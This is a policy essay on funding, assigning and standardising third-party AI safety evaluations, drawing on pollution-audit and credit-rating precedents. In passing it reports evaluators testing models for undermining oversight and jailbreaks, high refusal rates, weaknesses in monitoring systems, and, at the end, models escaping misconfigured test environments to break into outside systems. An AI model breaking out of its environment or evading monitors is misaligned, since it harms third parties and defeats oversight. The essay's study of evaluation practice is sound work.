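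LMArena had already changed its rules in April 2025, shortly before the paper appeared, to prevent confusion about which version of a model it had ranked. Meta had submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The version the public could download was different and ranked much lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Clearer labels keep readers from mistaking one version for another, but they don't show how many other versions a developer tried first.

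### Evidence from pollution audits

Environmental auditing provides much stronger evidence about payment and selection, because researchers could run a randomised experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues reported a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system, while the rest continued as before. The new system differed in several ways:

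- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The more honest reporting also led plants to reduce their emissions, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

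Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives explain the difference. However, the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without back-checks, or central payment without random assignment.

### Evidence from bond ratings

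Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but later began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's made this change first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P), another of the largest agencies, followed in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy is unlikely to explain why the gap closed.

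The rise in S&P's ratings was also concentrated among bonds that promised it larger fees and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a generous rating. One would expect this pattern if payment affected judgement. But the change in payment was not randomly assigned, and the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974.

The financial crisis of 2008 is a more famous example. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that could not get the top rating for a package of securities would go to another agency to get it. Investors relied on these ratings, and the securities later collapsed along with the housing market. Rating shopping can do harm on a large scale, but the crisis had many causes, so it is less clear evidence of the effect of payment than the change at S&P.

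### What carries over to AI

Both studies found bias among professionals whose reputations supposedly depended on accuracy. Concern for their reputations may therefore not protect AI evaluators from the same pressure. They face a similar incentive, because an evaluator that disappoints a developer can lose future work.

The size of the effect in Gujarat does not apply to AI evaluations. Auditors there knew the legal limit and could report a number just below it. Few AI evaluations have such a clear pass mark, so pressure on evaluators would more likely affect which tests they choose or how they word their conclusions. There is also no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results at anything like the rate in Gujarat.

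Back-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument to see whether the first reading was plausible. When two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions, they have no agreed instrument to settle the matter. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that present tests show much about a model outside the settings in which evaluators ran them. A second team could still repeat simple capability tests, check the data and look for errors in the reasoning.

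The greatest difference between rating bonds and evaluating AI is the evaluator's need for access. S&P had been able to rate bonds without taking money from the issuers, but an AI evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to the developer's unreleased models, records and staff. The developer can therefore reward or punish the evaluator by granting or refusing access, even if it never pays a fee. In this respect AI evaluation is closer to the audits in Gujarat, where an auditor needed to enter the plant, but there the state required the audit. Paying AI evaluators from another source would remove the pressure developers can apply through fees, but not the pressure they can apply through access.

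An investor-pays model would also be difficult to reproduce, because evaluations that everyone can read for free attract few paying subscribers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators needed "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Most proposals would keep developers paying but take away their control over the money.

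### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that developers would pay into and that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. Contributions would grow automatically as companies built more data centres, and donors could add to the fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

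The proposed amounts now look modest compared with the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest on average, which is four times the top of the proposed range. The proposal also relies on companies to join, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the industry's own Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. A company that disliked the fund's choice of assessors could stop contributing.

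Kalkar and colleagues would require companies by law to pay. A fund administrator would charge each company according to how much work its systems required. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator, and another public body would approve its budget. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block this work.

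Proposals for a fund that would pay and select evaluators draw on existing institutions. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on Meta for further contributions. In the United States, public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. This arrangement is therefore a good model for collecting money, but it does not show that a fund can take over the selection of auditors.

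In the United States, pharmaceutical companies pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's review of their drugs, and the agency decides whether to approve them. The companies cannot look for a more lenient reviewer because there is only one. The drawback is that the agency's mistakes affect every product.

### Assignment and fixed fees

A fund that pays evaluators does little to prevent rating shopping if developers can still choose their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the fund's administrator assign the work with the help of a committee whose members serve fixed terms. Evaluators would submit plans for the assessment, and the administrator would compare prices only among those with adequate methods, staff and security. If several qualified, the administrator would rotate the work among them or choose one by open competition. The developer could object to an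 evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but could not choose a replacement.

This would stop the developer from choosing its evaluator, and is the change most like random assignment in Gujarat. It works best when many evaluators are qualified. If only two can assess a particular risk, a developer can soon learn what to expect from each, and a conflict of interest with one leaves only the other. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies.

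A developer might also cooperate poorly with an evaluator it did not want. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators report that they had insufficient evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. This would deter withholding only if someone, such as a regulator or a large customer, acted on the finding.

Fixed fees address a narrower problem by preventing a developer from paying more for a more favourable result. But an evaluator paid the same for careful and careless work can save money by doing less, and a fee that is too low makes this worse. In Gujarat, the fixed fee came with back-checks and, later, extra pay for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues would instead pay in stages, for example after the evaluator collects the data and after it delivers evidence that others can inspect. They would give no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures,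 since a bonus for failures would encourage evaluators to exaggerate.

### Disclosing every evaluation

Developers could disclose every evaluation they commission without waiting for a new fund. They would record the evaluator, the exact version of the model and the purpose of the test before anyone knew the result. Later they would publish the result or explain why they had not.

A record of every evaluation would let readers see when a developer has advertised only its best score. Suppose a developer advertises a score of 85, and the record shows that it was the highest of ten independent evaluations of the same model. If each evaluation has a standard error of 10 points, readers should expect the true score to be closer to 70. If the developer published all ten scores, their average would be a better estimate than any single score. Its standard error would be about 3.2 points, because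 averaging ten independent errors divides the standard deviation by the square root of ten.

Disclosure has less effect on the choice of evaluator, because a developer can disclose every report and still hire only lenient evaluators. It could also miss informal tests that a developer never registered. The LMArena researchers found Meta's 27 versions because the models appeared on a public website, but outsiders cannot see confidential work. As a check, evaluators could publish their own lists of commissions for readers to compare with the developer's.

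The remedies therefore correct different choices, and none covers all three:

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Direct financial dependence on one developer | The choice of evaluator, unless the fund also makes it |
| Assignment by another body | The choice of a lenient evaluator | Access to the model, its records and staff |
| Fixed fee | Payment for a favourable result | Low effort and the hope of repeat work |
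| Disclosure of every evaluation | The choice of version and of the result shown | Lenient evaluators and unregistered tests |

The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence for combining assignment, central payment and independent checks than for any one of them alone. It did not test disclosure, and the case for disclosure rests mainly on arithmetic. But disclosure is the cheapest of the four measures, and a developer that wants readers to trust its favourable results could start disclosing with its next model.

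## Free-riding, and access given in return for ratings

Rivals can free-ride on a developer's published evaluations, and evaluators can use its confidential data without publishing anything in return. Rules that require evaluators to give something back are largely untested in AI. US financial regulators have tried such a rule, which gives credit rating agencies access to confidential data on condition that they produce ratings.

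### Sharing the cost of a common test

Suppose five developers would each gain $1 million from a new test that costs $3 million to build. Together they would gain $5 million, so the test is worth building. But a developer that pays for it alone loses $2 million, while one that waits for somebody else to pay gains $1 million. If all five wait, nobody builds the test.

If they split the cost equally, each would pay $600,000 and be $400,000 better off. But if one developer refuses, the other four can still pay $750,000 each and gain $250,000, while the one that refused gains the full $1 million. Every developer would therefore like to be the one that refuses. If two of them do, the remaining three pay $1 million each and gain nothing.

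Conditional pledges can solve this. Each developer promises $600,000, due only if all five sign, so a developer that refuses loses the test too. This can work for five companies that know one another, but it is much harder with 50, because a single refusal would cancel the project and the others would be tempted to drop the condition and go ahead. Compulsory payments into a pooled fund avoid the problem.

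Even if developers cooperate perfectly, they may not fund a test when most of the benefit goes to other people. If the test cost $6 million, the five developers would not build it, because together they would gain only $5 million. It would still be worth building if users and governments gained another $10 million, but some of the money would have to come from donors or taxpayers. Developers could also restrict the results to those who had paid, which would give them a reason to pay but keep the results from the public.

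Developers can free-ride on the access that other developers give evaluators, as well as on their funding. For example, any developer could read METR's Frontier Risk Report without having answered METR's questionnaire.

### Taking data and producing no rating

A rating agency that sees a competitor's files could copy the competitor's methods or learn which clients it is winning. The owner of the data bears the risk of a leak, and investors get no additional rating in return. An AI evaluator could likewise learn how one developer monitors its agents and use that knowledge in paid work for another. It might also want access mainly to help it recruit staff and raise money.

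The owner of confidential data can at least refuse to share it, but after bad experiences may shut out everyone, including evaluators who would have produced something useful. A rule that access must lead to a rating is meant to keep the data open to evaluators who use it.

The most developed rule of this kind is Rule 17g-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It covers structured finance, in which a bank or other company pools loans, such as mortgages, and sells securities that pay out from the pool. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2009) that it made the rule because some of the information behind a rating was usually not public, so an agency that had not been hired could not easily rate the security. As a result, many securities had ratings from only one or two agencies, all chosen and paid by the seller.

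The SEC wanted other agencies to issue unsolicited ratings, meaning ratings that nobody had commissioned. A lower unsolicited rating might expose a hired agency that was too generous. The SEC expected this risk to help hired agencies resist pressure from clients and to make rating shopping less rewarding. Agencies had to comply from June 2010.

### How Rule 17g-5 works

The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) and the certificate that the SEC printed in 2009 together set out the following procedure, which applies only to rating agencies registered with the SEC. The "arranger" is the issuer, sponsor or underwriter of the security.

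1. The hired agency keeps a password-protected website that lists every security it is about to rate for the first time. The list gives the type of security, the issuer's name, the date the rating process began and the address of the arranger's own website.
2. The arranger promises in writing to post on its website all the information it gives the hired agency for the rating, and to do so at the same time. The promise extends to information for monitoring the rating later and to anything a contractor supplies on the arranger's behalf.
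3. Other agencies can enter both websites if they file a certificate with the SEC every year. They certify that they will use the information only to determine or monitor ratings, and that they will keep it confidential.
4. In the same certificate, an agency promises to rate at least 10% of the issued securities whose information it opens that year, if it opens ten or more. It also has to maintain these ratings. In a later certificate it reports how many securities it opened and how many it rated.

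The SEC supervises rating agencies, so it made the hired agency responsible for obtaining the arranger's promise. An agency may not rate a security without a written promise on which it can reasonably rely. An arranger that repeatedly breaks such promises could therefore become unable to get its securities rated. Fitch and Moody's objected that this made agencies police their own clients.

An agency that opens the files of 40 issued securities must rate at least four of them, but an agency that opens only nine does not have to rate any.

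| Issued securities opened in a year | Ratings due |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 |
| 41 | 5 |

Securities that the arranger decides not to issue don't count. If 12 of the 40 are never issued, the agency has to rate 10% of the remaining 28, which rounds up to three.

The 10% quota applies to securities, although people often describe it as 10% of deals, and the SEC sometimes does too in its own commentary. One deal usually produces several securities, with different levels of risk. If every deal contained five, an agency that opened the data on 40 deals would have to rate 20 of the 200 securities. It could do that by rating everything in four of the deals.

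The difference matters more for an agency that opens nine deals. If each deal has five securities, the agency has opened 45 and has promised to rate at least five. However, an agency can also meet the test for access in the following year if it did not access information "10 or more times". It is unclear whether nine visits would satisfy that wording.

An agency that opens the files on 40 securities and rates only three has rated 7.5%, which is below the quota, so it cannot make the statement it needs for access the following year. If it opens no files that year, it may regain access the year after. The SEC can also grant relief to an agency that missed the quota in good faith, for example because the files showed that it lacked the expertise to rate a new type of security. Without this exception, agencies might have to publish ratings they did not trust.

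### Why 10%?

The SEC presented the 10% threshold as a balance. It wanted evidence that agencies were opening files to rate securities, without forcing them into work beyond their abilities. DBRS, a smaller rating agency, warned of a chilling effect and proposed that agencies keep a record of each deal they opened instead. The SEC replied that the threshold should not deter an agency that intended to produce ratings, and that removing it could encourage agencies to open files for other purposes, but it promised to watch the effect closely.

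The quota works like a charge for opening files. If an unsolicited rating costs $50,000 to produce, an agency that opens many files and rates exactly 10% of them pays an average of $5,000 per file. An agency that values a look at a competitor's deal at only $3,000 will not open files on a large scale. It may still open nine, which are free, and stop there because opening a tenth would require it to produce a rating.

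But if the agency can produce a passable rating for $5,000, the average charge falls to $500, and opening files out of curiosity becomes worthwhile again. The quota therefore deters free-riding only if someone checks that the ratings are reasonably good. The rule includes no such check on individual ratings. The SEC relied instead on a separate requirement that agencies publish their rating histories, so that investors could see which agencies had been right.

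### What followed

The number of unsolicited ratings would be the most direct measure of the rule's success, but the SEC's 2024 *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* does not report it. It estimates that six agencies are subject to this part of the rule, that about 1,480 new deals a year fall under it, and that compliance costs about $14.1 million a year. More than 80% of that cost comes from arrangers updating their websites every month for older deals. The certificates cost the six agencies less than $5,000 in total.

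Whether $14.1 million a year is a lot depends on how many unsolicited ratings are issued, and that number is missing. Compliance would cost $141,000 per rating if there were 100 a year, and $1.4 million if there were ten, not counting analysts' pay for doing the ratings. Fourteen years after the rule took effect, the SEC still wrote of the "potential issuance" of unsolicited ratings and of what they "may" reveal.

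Indirect evidence suggests that few unsolicited ratings appeared. American Banker's *Industry Pans Ratings-Assignment Board but Top Alternative Looks Flawed* reports that two trade associations that supported the rule asked the SEC to lower the 10% quota. One of them, the American Securitization Forum, also wanted written commentary to count towards the quota, arguing that small or new agencies could build a reputation more easily through commentary than through unsolicited ratings. The associations would have had less reason to ask for these changes if agencies had been meeting the quota comfortably.

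The two associations also wanted agencies to be able to open more websites. The rule sets no fixed limit, but the quota limits the number in practice. An agency that can afford to produce four ratings a year can view information on at most 40 securities.

Agencies did publish unsolicited comments on ratings, and the SEC's 2013 annual report credited these with making the market more transparent, according to Private Banker International. An agency can criticise a competitor's rating in a comment without issuing a rating of its own or keeping one up to date. In December 2012 the SEC had already listed changes to the Rule 17g-5 programme as one of three options for reform, along with an assignment system and other ways of paying agencies, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC recommended a roundtable as the next step.

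Agencies with free access to the data produce few ratings, and the simplest explanation is that nobody pays for them. An unsolicited rating helps every investor who reads it but earns the agency no fee, so the agency faces the same problem as a developer asked to build a shared test alone. The SEC made the data free, but agencies still had to pay for the analysis. It hoped that they would gain a reputation in return, and that agencies paid by subscribers would take part because they did not depend on arrangers for business.

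Agencies also raised practical difficulties before the rule took effect. Realpoint, which sold its ratings to subscribers, wanted unhired agencies to be able to question the arranger about the files, but the SEC declined to make arrangers answer. An agency that cannot ask questions is more likely to misread a complicated deal, and a mistake could damage its reputation. The Japan Credit Rating Agency thought the rule would favour large agencies with market power. Each explanation is plausible, but it is impossible to say how much each mattered without figures on who opened which files.

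In September 2010 S&P began to issue confidential ratings only for an issuer's internal use. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P Restricts Confidential Ratings to 'Internal Use'* (2010), this effectively placed the information involved outside Rule 17g-5.

The rule may have helped even where it produced no unsolicited ratings. Kevin Duignan, a senior manager at Fitch, said that it had ended "information arbitrage" because all the agencies now received the same information and knew it (Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013)). An arranger that hires two agencies can no longer easily give them different information. But one critic had warned in 2009 that arrangers would prefer whichever agency demanded the least information, since every document given to that agency would also go to its competitors.

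Duignan's remark is testimony from a company with a stake in the rule, and it concerns the information agencies received, not the accuracy of their ratings. The 2024 statement does not measure accuracy either. Measuring the rule's effect on accuracy would be hard, because the rule applied to all covered deals at once and took effect at about the same time as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which changed much else in financial regulation. Deals sold entirely outside the United States by foreign issuers are exempt, but they differ too much from American deals for a simple comparison.

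### Are unsolicited ratings honest?

The SEC acknowledged that an unhired agency might issue a flattering rating to win the arranger's business next time. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2014) studies the opposite strategy. It models an agency that can inflate its ratings, can rate companies that have not requested a rating, and cares about its reputation with investors.

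In one model of credit ratings, an agency that can publish unfavourable unsolicited ratings can charge higher fees, because it can threaten companies that refuse to pay. Publishing such ratings also shows investors that the agency is willing to criticise, which makes its favourable ratings more credible. Under certain conditions, the agency therefore applies stricter standards than it would if it could rate only paying clients.

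In the model, unsolicited ratings are lower on average than solicited ones because weaker companies choose not to buy ratings, not because the ratings are biased. Suppose 60 of 100 companies are financially strong and 40 are weak. All the strong companies buy a rating because it will help them borrow cheaply, and the weak ones decline. If the agency then rates the weak companies accurately without being commissioned, all its unsolicited ratings will be poor.

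Studies of actual ratings have found such a gap. For example, Winnie Poon (2003) found that S&P's unsolicited ratings of companies outside the United States were lower than its solicited ones, after allowing for differences in the companies' finances. Companies that buy a rating may give the agency favourable private information, which would leave unsolicited ratings lower even if the agency did not intend to punish anyone. A gap in the averages alone therefore cannot show whether agencies used their ratings as a threat.

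METR's uninvited tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models are the nearest equivalent in AI. If developers commission outside tests mainly when they expect good results, uninvited tests will produce worse results on average, even when evaluators are equally strict with everyone. METR has little reason to threaten developers with bad results, since it accepts no fees. An evaluator that published a harsh uninvited report and then offered the same developer its paid services would raise more suspicion.

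### When developers test each other

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried exchanging access directly. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models through an API, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI tested, among other things, how well Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, how often they invented facts and how they handled conflicting instructions.

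Each company reported both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, and so made fewer false statements than o3 and o4-mini, which answered more often.

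An exchange like this deals with both kinds of free-riding. Each company evaluated the other in return for being evaluated itself, and neither could collect information without giving access. Neither paid the other, and no quota was needed because either could have ended the arrangement if the other contributed nothing.

The exchange also has limits as a template for third-party evaluation. The two companies are competitors, so each had a reason to find fault with the other, but also a reason to be gentle in case the other retaliated. They tested models already on sale, too late to affect those releases. A company that knows its own models well may also design tests that suit them. An independent evaluator could not join such an exchange on equal terms, since it has no advanced model to offer.

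### What evaluators give back

Evaluators can benefit developers in other ways, most directly by telling them what they find before publishing it, as METR did with the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring systems. Developers can also use successful jailbreaks to improve their safeguards. An evaluator that publishes nothing may therefore still have given the developer something valuable in exchange for access.

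Test material is harder to share. Developers can use an evaluator's tasks to repeat a test on later models without waiting for another visit, but a later model may then score well because it was trained on those tasks or similar ones. An evaluator could hand over some tasks after publishing its report and keep others secret for future tests. The developer could then reuse the shared tasks, and the evaluator could still compare scores on the two sets for signs that a model was trained on the shared ones.

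These benefits all go to the developer. Under Rule 17g-5, by contrast, an agency owes the market a rating, which the arranger may well dislike. If an AI evaluator's only obligation is to be useful to the developer, it is closer to a contractor, and the public benefits only to the extent that the developer acts on the evaluator's advice.

### A 10% quota for AI evaluators

No AI access agreement with public terms contains a quota like the SEC's, which applies to everything a rating agency opens in a year. Some agreements, such as Apollo Research's with OpenAI, provide for publication, but only for a particular engagement.

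A direct copy of Rule 17g-5 would have almost no effect in AI because there are too few models. METR lists nine reports for all of 2025. An evaluator that accessed data on nine models in a year and published nothing would comply with the rule. With a lower threshold, the 10% requirement would be awkward to apply, because an evaluator that accessed data on three models would have to publish 0.3 reports, which in practice means one or none.

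Evaluators could also meet a quota with low-effort work. Someone can run a standard set of questions through an API and publish the score in an afternoon, while METR took about nine weeks to review one section of an Anthropic risk report. Under a simple count, each would be one evaluation. An evaluator that wanted to see a developer's internal documents could meet the quota with the quick score and say nothing about the documents.

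A 10% quota also lets the evaluator choose which tenth of its findings to publish. If it examined 40 systems and reported on only the four safest, readers would get a misleading picture of the other 36. This matters less in structured finance, where the hired agency's rating is normally public, than in AI, where the evaluator's report may be the only independent account of a system.

Even a 10% quota would put small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose each planned report has a 20% chance of failing for reasons beyond the evaluator's control, such as too little testing time. A small group that opens ten models and can produce only one report then has a 20% chance of missing its quota and losing access. A large evaluator that opens 40 models and plans seven reports, three more than it needs, has only about a 3% chance of missing its quota if the failures are independent. The small group would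 have to double its work to have one spare report.

Under a quota, Apollo Research would have faced this problem when it declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. Declining was more responsible than publishing a weak report to fill the quota. Any such rule would therefore have to accept a published statement that the evidence was insufficient, much as the SEC allows relief for agencies that miss their quota in good faith.

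A developer that can veto reports could cause an evaluator to miss its quota and then exclude it for that reason. The SEC anticipated a similar problem and warned arrangers not to use confidentiality agreements to make it harder for unhired agencies to issue ratings. Requiring AI evaluators to publish would be fair only once they had the right to do so.

A reporting duty for each engagement would suit AI better than a percentage quota. For every model or set of records it opened, an evaluator would state what access it had received and, by a fixed date, publish its findings or explain why it could not reach any. The more confidential material it had seen, the fuller its report would have to be. This would work even for an evaluator that examines one model a year, and would prevent evaluators from choosing which results to leave out. Each model would cost more than under a 10% quota, so small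 groups would probably open fewer models unless someone paid for the reports.

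## Standards for evaluators and checks on their work

A rule that counts published reports doesn't distinguish careful evaluations from careless ones, and readers often can't either. Suppose two evaluators each report that a model failed all 50 tasks in a test of dangerous chemistry. One spent three weeks trying different prompts and tools, while the other spent an afternoon using the default settings. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, because buyers cannot judge its quality even after receiving it.

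To trust an evaluation score, a reader needs to know whether the evaluators are competent, whether their method is valid, and whether they applied it properly this time. Competent virologists can write and mark a multiple-choice test without a mistake, yet a high score may be weak evidence that the model could help a novice in a laboratory. Competent evaluators can also misapply a valid method, for example if a software error counts refusals as wrong answers. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that different bodies certify evaluators, assess methods and inspect finished work. Few of these bodies exist yet, and current standards mostly cover evaluators' working conditions and what they disclose.

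### The AEF-1 standard

Experts at an October 2024 workshop called for standardised evaluation practices, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, chairs the Forum. METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*.

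Evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily and answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, groups its conditions under five headings and explains how it meets each one:

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety training or filters. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if its access was insufficient. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, NPR reports.
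- **Conflicts of interest.** SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it discloses this and never accepts money that depends on the result. No developer may control its work. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also excludes individuals from evaluating a company in which they or their immediate family directly own shares.
- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its own reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
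- **Transparent methods and results.** Readers learn which tests SecureBio ran, with what software and settings, on which versions of the model and for how long. If access was too limited, the report explains how this probably affected the judgement of risk.
- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property. Developers cannot remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

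An evaluator could meet all five conditions and still do poor work. Readers learn that the evaluator had enough time and freedom, but must judge for themselves whether it used them well.

Evaluations can also go ahead without meeting the "minimum" conditions. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio received four, a fifth of the time AEF-1 describes as often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. Readers could then give the results less weight, but SecureBio still got no more time under the standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

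METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Readers cannot tell from these disclosures whether the ties affected the findings.

### The September letter and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum also wrote *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a public letter of 18 September 2026 that makes demands of all frontier developers. Besides the limits on ownership, business ties and payment described earlier, the signatories want evaluators to examine serious incidents and the companies' training, deployment and oversight practices, as well as the models. They also want evaluators to disclose their methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the work.

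Another of the letter's conditions is that each developer host several evaluation organisations and encourage them to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees. This would help readers judge the quality of the evaluations, because a disagreement between two competent teams shows which conclusions depend on the choice of method. However, hosting several organisations would cost more and occupy more of the few available evaluators.

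OpenAI publicly supports some of these principles. In September it said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. But neither the letter nor OpenAI's statement gives evaluators a way to enforce the principles.

Critics have asked whether the Forum's own members are independent enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of its twelve member organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. He also points to a "revolving door" of staff. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the organisations he discusses, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran a philanthropic AI programme.

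Bak-Coleman examines the standard itself in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He imagines a man who co-founded an AI company with his sister. The man leaves, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father invested in the company, and his charity funds the new organisation. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he fears that he would lose both the job and future invitations if he wrote a critical report.

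The rule on shares would exclude this evaluator if "immediate family" includes siblings. But Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His other objection is that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but does not expressly forbid that competitor from controlling them.

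Some of these gaps look easy to close. The Forum could forbid evaluators from discussing jobs with a company they are assessing, and ask large donors to declare their investments. Personal ties are harder to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A strict ban on past connections could exclude many of the people most likely to notice a subtle fault.

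### What government institutes ask evaluators to disclose

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the European Union. Canada's contribution to the network's series on good practice is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from its industry department, ISED. It recommends that evaluators disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

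ISED illustrates why uncertainty matters with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If each model answered its own random sample of questions, each would need roughly 600 questions for a four-point gap to be statistically significant. Readers who see only the two scores may mistake a chance difference for a real one.

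In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, which the UK's AISI says should make evaluations easier to compare. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. Under the guidance, evaluators should first define what they want to measure, inspect the questions by hand where possible, and compare the automated marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Without that comparison, a marking program that rewards long answers could make a model that writes them look more capable.

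Evaluators should also record every change to their procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An evaluator looking for a model's upper limit may legitimately try 20 prompts and report the best score, but that score would mislead a reader who wanted to know how the model typically performs. Without the record, readers can't tell whether a score represents the model's best or typical performance.

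The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, which make up most of the work METR and Apollo Research do. The network chose to cover automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably run them first, so its most detailed advice applies to relatively simple work.

Developers' own reports need standards too, because a system card can reduce an evaluator's findings to a paragraph and leave out the evaluator's careful explanation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests. The standard covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result influenced decisions.

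### Repeating a test that must stay secret

The best way to check an evaluation is to repeat it, which requires the questions, settings and marking rules. In biology and cybersecurity, publishing these could help people build weapons or carry out attacks. Even harmless questions stop being useful as tests once developers train models on them.

ISED suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would learn how an evaluator built and checked a test, perhaps with invented examples. Governments and other trusted organisations could receive the sensitive material under controls, and developers would learn about vulnerabilities so they could fix them. A second evaluator with the full material could repeat the test, but everyone else would have to trust that evaluator's report.

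SecureBio compares models' scores on shared and private tasks. For its private tests, it gives developers only overall statistics, without solutions or scoring details. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but also harder for a developer to show that SecureBio marked an answer wrongly.

The comparison works only if the secret set is large enough. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 shared tasks and 65% on 100 secret tasks of equal difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 26 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 secret tasks, the interval would be about −7 to 37 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. According to ISED, evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. It warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so a large proportion of the questions may have to stay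 secret.

### Test environments that let models out

Evaluators also have to prevent their tests from doing harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluation environments had let its models break into three organisations' systems. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, according to SoftwareSeni's *The evaluation trust paradox and independent AI safety verification*.

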